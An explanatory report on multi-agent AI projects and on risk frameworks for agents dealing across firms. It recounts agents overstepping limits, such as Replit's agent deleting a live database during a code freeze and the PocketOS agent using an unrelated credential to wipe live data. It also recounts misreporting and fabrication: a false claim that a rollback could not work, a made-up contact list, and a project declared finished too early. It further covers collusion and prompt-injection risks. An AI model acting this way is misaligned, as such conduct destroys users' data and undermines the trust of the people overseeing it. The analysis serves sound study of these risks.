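Anthropic fixed most of this by changing the prompts. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on sources and limits on its task. It also follows rules for how much effort to use: one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. Human testers found that the agents preferred pages written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative sources, a problem the automatic scoring had missed.

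In an internal Anthropic test, a team of agents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. But the team probably used nearly four times as many tokens, since Anthropic's single agents typically use about four times as many as a chat and its teams about 15 times as many. Anthropic attributes the success of such teams mainly to the extra tokens, so the result does not show that a team would beat a single agent using the same number of tokens.

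### Hundreds of agents on one web browser

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had agents write a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several designs that failed first. In one, agents of equal rank coordinated through a shared file that listed each agent's task. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, and agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three. If waiting for the lock were the only cause of the slowdown, an output equal to that of two or three agents would put the coefficient a in Gunther's law at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, compared with 0.05 in the earlier example.

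Removing the locks reduced waiting but not confusion. Because no agent was responsible for the whole browser, each chose small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts. Lin then put one agent in charge of planning, assigning tasks, reviewing code and merging it. That agent had too many duties and began to do the work itself, stop other agents and declare the project finished too early.

In the design that worked, each planner divides its part of the project into tasks but writes no code. It can hand a large part to a subplanner. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code without contacting other workers, and sends a single report to the planner that set the task. This system ran for a week without human help and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour.

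Lin also had to remove some checks to reach that speed. An agent that inspected and merged everyone's work became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. When every commit had to be free of errors, one typo could stop all work while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote each other's repairs. Lin let small errors through, and found that other agents soon fixed them and that the error rate stayed low and steady. Before a release, an agent would still have to clean up a copy of the code. This approach suited a browser that nobody used yet, but it wouldn't suit an accounts office, which can't let wrong payments through and rely on agents to correct them later.

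The commit count also measures activity, not quality. The same is true of Cursor's figures of over a million lines of code and trillions of tokens, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Lin reports that the first simple version of the browser had a structure that could not be extended into a full browser, and blames the initial instructions people gave.

### A compiler and its reference

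In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a smaller team with no orchestrator. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. It could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. An agent locked a task by adding a small file named after the task, and if two agents tried to lock the same one, the version-control system made the second choose another. Locks probably worked better here than at Cursor because each lock covered only one task, whereas every agent at Cursor needed the same file.

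The team of sixteen agents made good progress while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different test. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so every agent reached the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, and the team achieved no more than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault was in how the agents' compiler had handled its files, and further tests could narrow it down. This let different agents look for different bugs in different files.

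Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic tests to block commits that damaged working code. Lin, by contrast, had relaxed the rule for commits. They may have differed because a strict check does less harm when it holds up 16 agents instead of several hundred, and because Carlini could use large compiler test suites that other people had already written.

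The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites, but even its most optimised output ran less efficiently than GCC's output with optimisation switched off. It also relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. According to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining faults, but the fixes kept breaking other features, which suggests that the project was close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could maintain.

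### From dozens of agents to thousands

The largest recent projects are in mathematics, where agents can write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In August 2026, Anthropic had a team of agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, but nobody had produced a complete version that a computer could check.

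The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. Agents on the platform share a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs (DAPLab, 2026). An agent can prove one statement by assuming those directly below it, which other agents prove separately. Each agent therefore needs to understand only a small part of the project, and the tree shows which statements still need a proof.

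Lean accepts no proof of a false statement, so a false statement wastes work but does not corrupt the final result. Other agents usually checked statements before anyone tried to prove them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that on the last morning an agent admitted it had approved a false statement. Another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about.

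The platform had checked each proof separately, so when it marked the theorem as proved, an agent warned colleagues that the result still needed an independent recheck. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems, built them as a single project and ran two outside checking programs. All of these checks confirmed the proof.

The 13 million lines are correct, but working in isolation also made them hard to maintain. By Claude's own count, about two in five theorem statements in the files repeat one from another file word for word. Moving the project to a newer version of Lean required individual repairs to 19% of the main proof files.

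Unlike the agents on the Fermat project, those described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had no published proof to follow. They were trying to determine whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other. It asked some groups to prove that a breakdown can happen and others to prove that it cannot.

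Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that solution to the groups working on Navier–Stokes and moved agents from other problems into those groups. It also used Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to other groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found a solution in which a breakdown occurs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

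The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. That many agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message had one recipient, most pairs never exchanged a message. Sparse communication may have helped keep such a large group manageable. Nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would also have found the solution, because OpenAI was trying to solve the problem, not to measure the best team size.

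### Seventeen million lines of proof

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, determines how closely the count of prime numbers follows its expected value. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes steering the work towards a promising simplified setting and its full-scale counterpart, after which Claude supplied many of the decisive ideas. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts these months of expert guidance with earlier AI results, most of which came from a single prompt.

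*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof filled 175,187 files and contained about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A version in ordinary prose had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. If each theorem or lemma had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, an unchecked proof of this size would have a 56% chance of containing at least one error.

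Lean removes that problem because its kernel, a small program that applies fixed logical rules, checks every step. If a step fails, the agent has to try again, so later steps can't build on the mistake. A longer proof therefore takes more computing time but is no less certain. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker then checked the full exported proof in less than half an hour.

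People still have to check that the computer has verified the right theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and that several checkers accepted it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main public library. The statement is the same length whether the proof runs to 17 million lines or 17 pages, so the amount of human judgement needed does not grow with the proof. Code review lacks this advantage because every change can do something different.

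A checker can also have faults. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers during 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Volunteers therefore used checkers written by different people in different programming languages, which are less likely to share a bug. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof of its soundness. Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

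Three days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. A shorter proof should be easier to understand, and Lean makes shortening it safer because any new version has to prove the same statement. Dehaye (2026) recounts in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that volunteers trimmed the code to 13.7 million lines in six days. Meanwhile, researchers at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote it in about 478,000 lines. Their most compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and Jay reports that an ordinary 12-core machine can build it in one to two hours.

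Over the next two days, contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes to the longer of the two rewritten editions, but that edition stayed at about 480,000 lines. Lean could check that each change was valid, but not whether it made the proof simpler or easier to understand.

Few kinds of work have a checker this complete. In an accounts office, a program can confirm that every payment matches an order and that the books agree with the bank, but no program can prove that a cash forecast is sensible or that a new supplier is honest.

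### A database deleted during a code freeze

The best-known accidents involve agents with access to live data. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

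The agent wrote afterwards that it had "panicked" when a query returned no data. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it after the event in the same way as any other text. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database, but he tried one and it worked.

The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent did its development work on the same database that held the application's real data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company said it would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change code.

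### The disputed outage at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business two months earlier. According to its sources inside the company, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and the agent had decided to delete the environment and recreate it. The outage affected a tool that customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's regions in mainland China.

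Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of the cause and blamed user error, saying that an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended. It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. Amazon called the event very limited and denied the newspaper's report of a second outage involving AI.

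The two accounts are largely compatible, since the agent may have chosen a drastic repair and the role may have allowed it to carry it out. Amazon's explanation does not establish whether an engineer with the same permissions would have made the same choice. After the outage, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems, so it evidently saw the lack of such a review as a weakness, whoever made the mistake.

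### Nine seconds at PocketOS

A case from April 2026 is unusually well documented because both the customer and the hosting company described it publicly. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a test environment, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

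The agent searched for a credential that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the account, including the power to delete data. The agent guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. It sent one request, and Railway's system deleted the live data without asking for confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds, and the latest separate backup was three months old.

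PocketOS began rebuilding its customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the agent had used an old interface that lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere, and that the company had since added one. Crane criticised both Cursor's safeguards and Railway's design. A narrower credential would have stopped the agent's request, and a delay or a backup stored elsewhere would have made the deletion much less harmful.

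### Mistakes that could be undone

In all three accidents, the agent had access to a live system, and a deletion took effect without requiring anyone else's approval. The companies responded by separating databases, adding a reviewer and delaying deletions. These measures would help against any agent, or a careless engineer, because they do not depend on the model making better decisions.

Agents in the successful projects made similar mistakes but did far less damage. Carlini let the agents act without asking permission but ran each one in a container, an isolated environment on the computer. When one agent accidentally ran a command that killed its own loop, only that run ended. At Cursor, each worker changed its own copy of the code, and bad commits could be undone with version control. In the Lean projects, a proof had no effect until the checker accepted it.

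This comparison can't show how much the safeguards contributed. Code and proofs are easy to copy, test and discard, so projects that produce them might have gone well even with looser controls. Payments and customer databases are inherently riskier. A company can still use the same approach, in which agents draft actions, a program or a person checks them, and a separate system with its own narrow permissions carries them out.

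### Which cases reach the public

Companies that sell models and coding tools wrote most of the project reports, and they have a reason to publish their successes. OpenAI started its agents on every open Millennium Prize problem, each of which carries a $1 million award, but its announcement was about the one the agents solved. Readers who saw only that result would overestimate the chance that a large team of agents solves any given problem.

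Failures are sometimes reported. Scientific American described an earlier attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in which Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work and used 60 subagents to vet its approaches. Claude improved a related result but did not prove the hypothesis. Anthropic also disclosed that its first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem had failed, though in a report on the attempt that succeeded.

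Reports of accidents are biased in a different way. A deleted database is easy to notice and makes a good story, especially if the agent appears to confess. An agent that slightly overpays suppliers for months may never be noticed, and a company that does notice has little reason to announce it. The public record therefore probably overrepresents sudden deletions relative to slow, hard-to-notice errors, and misses many accidents of both kinds.

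For a fairer record, builders would need to announce large projects before starting them and publish the results whether or not they succeed. Companies would also need to report accidents together with the number of runs in which one could have happened. An accounts office can keep its own record by logging every payment it reverses, every payment it stops just in time, and the total number its agents prepare.

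## Risk analyses of agents that work across organisations

The deletion at PocketOS involved four companies: PocketOS, its hosting service, the maker of its coding tool and the developer of the model. Only PocketOS was using an agent. When companies on both sides of a deal use agents, each company controls only part of what happens, and a mistake can become a binding order before any person sees it.

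### A wrong quantity in three firms

Suppose the manufacturer needs 500 more steel brackets, which cost $4.20 each. Its purchasing agent sends the supplier's agent an order with a quantity of 500 at the list price. The supplier sells these brackets in boxes of ten, so its agent records an order for 500 boxes. That is 5,000 brackets for $21,000, instead of 500 for $2,100. The supplier's agent then books a truck from a carrier's agent for ten times the necessary weight.

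| Handoff | Who can see the trace | Who can stop it | Who can undo it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, from buyer to supplier | Each firm sees its own agent's trace and the messages they exchanged | The buyer before sending, the supplier before accepting | Both firms together, unless the contract lets the buyer cancel | Buyer or supplier, depending on what "quantity" means in the contract |
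| Booking, from supplier to carrier | Supplier and carrier, each on its own side; the buyer sees nothing | Supplier or carrier, until the truck leaves | The supplier, perhaps for a cancellation fee | The supplier owes the carrier, whoever made the mistake |
| Delivery, from carrier to buyer | The carrier; the others see only tracking updates | The buyer, by refusing the surplus | Nobody; the boxes have to travel back | Buyer or supplier, whichever has to pay for the return |

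These positions are typical, but the firms' contracts could change them. No single trace reveals the mistake, because the manufacturer's and supplier's traces both show an order for 500 and the carrier's shows only a weight. To find the error, someone has to compare what the manufacturer and the supplier meant by a unit.

A manager at the manufacturer has to approve any payment above $10,000, so somebody will probably notice the error when the invoice arrives, but by then the boxes will be in the warehouse. If the supplier takes back the 450 surplus boxes for a 15% restocking fee and return shipping costs $600, the manufacturer could owe $3,435, more than the price of the brackets it wanted.

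### Failures sorted by who governs the agents

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort such cases by the rules the agents' owners share. They wrote their framework, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for the Australian government, which published it in August.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, such as a contract or a marketplace's terms. In open environments, agents deal with unknown parties without common rules. The purchasing chain is only partly federated, because the manufacturer has a contract with the supplier but probably none with the carrier.

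A company can move from one tier to another without noticing. For example, a help desk built for human customers becomes part of a multi-agent system when a customer connects an agent to it, even though the company never tested it with agents.

For each tier, Reid and colleagues list conditions that make failure more likely, the failures that can follow, and controls that might prevent or limit them. The table covers the main failures between organisations.

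| Failure | Main drivers | Some recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Agents give the same term different meanings | Firms define their terms separately | Shared vocabulary, joint tests |
| Malicious instructions spread from agent to agent | Agents act on text from outsiders | Input filters, narrow permissions, labels showing where data came from |
| Agents deceive, collude or exhaust a shared resource | Owners' interests differ and agents deal repeatedly | Rules of conduct, quotas, monitoring of the whole market |
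| Many agents act at once and destabilise a market | Agents react to the same signals | Delays before transactions, automatic trading halts |
| An agent agrees a deal that its owner did not authorise | Permissions are out of date and neither side can cancel alone | Fresh authority checks, cooling-off periods |
| Nobody can reconstruct what happened | Each firm keeps its own logs | Shared identities, signed records |

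The wrong bracket order belongs in the first row. Reid and colleagues rate fixed message formats among the best controls for agents within a company, but warn that a format does not define what its fields mean. The two agents could both have filled in a "quantity" field correctly by their own definitions. A better safeguard is for both agents to state the full terms before either commits, because a confirmation for 5,000 brackets at $21,000 would reveal the mistake.

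The framework also includes an example of an unauthorised purchase. A company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises during the negotiation that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The agent could have prevented this by checking the limit again just before committing. Without that check, the company has to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

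Collusion is harder to control because the companies whose agents collude benefit from it. Two suppliers' agents may each learn that the other matches every price cut, and both may then keep prices high without exchanging a message. Customers pay the higher prices, so the marketplace has to monitor for collusion.

Reid and colleagues present the controls as options and leave each organisation to weigh their cost against the possible harm. They give few measurements of how much each control reduces failures, so a company can use the list to find gaps in its controls but not to calculate its remaining risk.

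### Oversight saturation

Oversight saturation, one of the failures in the framework, occurs when agents produce more work than the people responsible can meaningfully review. It starts inside a single company and gets worse when agents work across companies. According to Reid and colleagues, reviewers trust the agents too readily, tire of repeated requests and eventually approve by reflex. Over time they may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can happen long before a visible failure.

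The framework's main remedy is to treat review as a limited resource. A company sets a maximum load for each reviewer and tracks how long cases wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule an agent. When the load exceeds the limit, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. It also adds known errors to the queue to measure how many reviewers catch, and reserves some decisions for people, much as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. Reid and colleagues do not give a figure for a safe load, which probably varies too much between tasks for a single number to be useful.

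When companies' agents deal with each other, a company may not be able to protect itself just by slowing its own agents. If a supplier's agent sends a manufacturer 200 order confirmations an hour, the manufacturer cannot make it send fewer. If their contract also treats silence as acceptance, every confirmation that the manufacturer's staff don't have time to read becomes binding. The two firms can prevent this by agreeing that orders above a certain value need an explicit reply.

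### An earlier map of the risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and in collusion, agents cooperate where they ought to compete. The wrong order is miscoordination, because all three firms wanted the right delivery, while the argument over who pays for the return is conflict.

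The older framework also describes seven risk factors: private information, how agents are connected, pressures that favour undesirable behaviour, feedback between agents that adapt to each other, the difficulty of making credible promises, abilities or goals that emerge only in groups, and new security weaknesses. Most of these reappear in some form in the 2026 framework, which also identifies who can act on each failure. That makes the 2026 framework more useful to a company, while the older one covers more settings, including military ones.

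Hammond and colleagues argue that agents can come into conflict even when each serves its owner faithfully, because the owners may want different things. With a better model, the agent might have checked whether 500 meant brackets or boxes, but the supplier would be no more willing to pay for the return.

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues noted that groups of advanced agents were still rare. In 2026, Reid and colleagues consulted organisations including marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, and found that they still rarely connected agents to each other deliberately. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for companies such as DHL, but the other party is usually a person. A purchase handled by three firms' agents is therefore plausible in the near term but not yet common.

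### Identity, permission and records

Before a supplier's agent accepts an order, it needs to verify which company the purchasing agent represents and what that agent is allowed to buy. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available technology in November and concluded that it is much better at establishing technical access than legal authority.

Two protocols handle much of the communication. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data, and its developers released a revision in July 2026. The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), now at version 1.0, lets agents from different organisations exchange messages and tasks. An A2A agent lists its skills and security requirements in a file called an Agent Card. Signing the card is optional. A signature proves that the holder of a certain key issued the card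 and that nobody has altered it, but not that the manufacturer has authorised a $21,000 order.

| What the firms need | Available in late 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Company identity systems, standards for portable credentials | A widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents |
| Delegated permission | Access tokens, signed payment mandates | A common way to prove authority for other acts |
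| Shared protocols | MCP and A2A | Agreed meanings for business terms |
| Trusted logs | Tracing within each firm, digital signatures | A joint record as standard practice |
| Compensation | Refunds, cancellation periods, dispute processes | A way to halt or reverse actions across platforms |

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for instance, requires a human sponsor for every agent, but Blycha and colleagues point out that the other company in a deal cannot check who the sponsor is. MCP grants access using OAuth 2.1, a widely used standard that is still formally a draft. An access token can show that an agent may use the supplier's ordering service, but not how much it may spend there.

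The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to closing this gap. The user signs a mandate, which the agent presents to the payment service as proof of the user's instruction. The mandate covers only a purchase and its payment, so it would not show that an agent may accept new delivery terms, for example.

Reid and colleagues recommend that each firm sign the record of its own agent's actions, so that both sides can trust the logs. A common system of identities would link the records. The signatures would make any later alteration detectable, but they would not prove that a recorded action took place. In the bracket case, honest signed records would show what the agents wrote, but the firms would still argue about what 500 meant. The contract has to settle that kind of dispute.

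Public bodies have so far contributed more guidance than shared infrastructure. Singapore's media and technology regulator issued a governance framework for agents in January 2026, and Australia's signals intelligence agency and its partners in the Five Eyes alliance published advice on adopting them. The World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards organisation, has standards for portable digital identities, but they don't specify which issuers to trust. Let's Encrypt, a free service, solved a similar problem for websites by issuing security certificates automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could do the same for agents, but wrote in August that none had taken this on.

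### When everyone depends on the same model

The three firms may choose their agents separately and still end up with the same model. Reid and colleagues note that a company cannot see or influence which models its partners use, unless their agreement requires them to disclose it. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so a confirmation from another firm's agent may be a weaker check than it appears. For example, two copies could both overlook the missing unit in "500 at list price".

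An outage at a shared provider can also stop every firm that uses it at once. If all three firms rely on a provider that is unavailable 1% of the time, the chain stops 1% of the time. With three independent, equally reliable providers, at least one firm would be without its agent about 3% of the time. Sharing a provider therefore interrupts the chain less often, but each outage also stops every other chain that depends on that provider. During such an outage, companies and their competitors all need staff who can still take orders by hand.

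Agents can also fail together when none of them is malfunctioning. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest energy supplier, which raises its price in response to the surge, so they all switch again. Delays between a decision and its effect would slow this cycle. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices swing too far, but no single operator could halt agents across many marketplaces, and it is unclear who would be liable for the interruption.

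Using different models only partly prevents errors from spreading between agents. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files, OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet looked for the list, did not find it and created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The error spread between models from different companies because they trusted the same files.

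### Why stopping the agent may not end the obligation

Once the manufacturer discovers the mistake, it can disable its purchasing agent, but that does not cancel the order and may not protect the manufacturer from further orders. Blycha and colleagues explain that withdrawing an agent's permission ends its actual authority but not necessarily its apparent authority. An outsider may rely on apparent authority if the owner has presented the agent as authorised and the outsider does not know that the permission has been withdrawn. In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man's insanity had ended his agent's actual authority, but he was still liable to a trader who had not heard of the change.

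An order already in the supplier's queue when the manufacturer disables the agent could raise the same issue. The manufacturer therefore also has to notify its suppliers, and its contracts should state when that notice takes effect.

In September 2026, NVIDIA announced a hardware design that it says can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted environment. The bracket order would not trigger such a system, because the agent sent it to an approved supplier over an approved connection. Even a successful quarantine does not settle who pays for what the agent did beforehand.

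Blycha and colleagues propose an architecture to connect the technical and legal steps. Companies would register each agent under a responsible person or firm and write its authority into contracts that software can read. A program would check each action against those contracts before the action took effect, and would notify the other firms' systems if an agent's authority was withdrawn. A limit on order value in such a contract could have stopped the bracket order, but a contract that left "quantity" undefined might not have. The architecture would also do little to control unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues are testing it in simulations but have not yet published results, so its benefits are still unproven.

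### Who is responsible

The company that deploys an agent is the party most likely to be liable for the agent's actions. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues argue that companies also cannot escape liability by calling an agent unpredictable. Negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happens, and published reports of accidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions.

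Companies that supply the technology can also be held responsible. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), an American court allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including an incident in July at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The case may help establish what safeguards developers owe the public.

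Some lawyers favour strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its agent causes even if the company was not careless. Victims would not have to prove fault. Blycha and colleagues object that companies might avoid agents altogether unless they had practical ways to limit and insure the risk. The manufacturer and the supplier would also still have to work out whose agent caused the loss.

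Regulation is unlikely to settle this soon. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the European Union's AI Act fits agents poorly because it is designed for systems with clear boundaries when they enter use, fairly stable risks, and distinct roles for developers and users. Agents gain new tools, adapt as they work and combine parts from several companies. Most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems, which probably don't include an agent that buys brackets. The EU has also delayed those obligations to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

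### How strong the evidence is

Most of these analyses rest on expert reasoning, simulations and comparisons with older technology. In one simulation that Reid and colleagues cite, agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource, such as a fishery, even though they could have sustained it. Such results cannot show how often this failure will happen in companies, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that data on real cases are scarce.

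The clearest measurement these risk analyses cite of harm from automated systems at competing firms comes from pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, not from language models. After stations adopted the algorithms, profit margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no explicit means of communicating. Evidence on language-model agents is more limited. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant malicious instructions in posts, but this figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

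Gardhouse and colleagues describe one small commercial trial, at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, in which Anthropic's vending-machine agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The agent was dealing with people, who manipulated it, so the loss is only weak evidence of how two companies' agents would treat each other.

### What existing controls already cover

Companies have long done business through employees who make mistakes or exceed their authority, and they have ways to limit the damage. Reid and colleagues accept that several of these controls carry over to agents, including narrow permissions, audit trails, checks on suppliers and the rule that nobody may both initiate and approve an important action. Payment companies are adapting too. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks see that an agent made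 a purchase.

This view is persuasive for the bracket order, because the two companies could deal with the mistake without new law or a new protocol. The manufacturer could require the supplier to confirm the total price of every order, and could apply its own $10,000 approval rule to that total as well as to the payment. A manager would then see the $21,000 total before the supplier booked a truck. A returns clause would settle who pays if the mistaken order still went through.

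Ordinary controls are weaker against strangers, who may have no contract and can return under a new name. They are also weaker against errors that are made quickly and repeated. If a clerk misreads an order for single brackets as an order for boxes of them, the first customer to receive too many will probably report it. An agent could make the same mistake with 300 customers before the first delivery arrives. A supplier that uses agents therefore also needs to limit how many orders they can accept before a person checks a sample.
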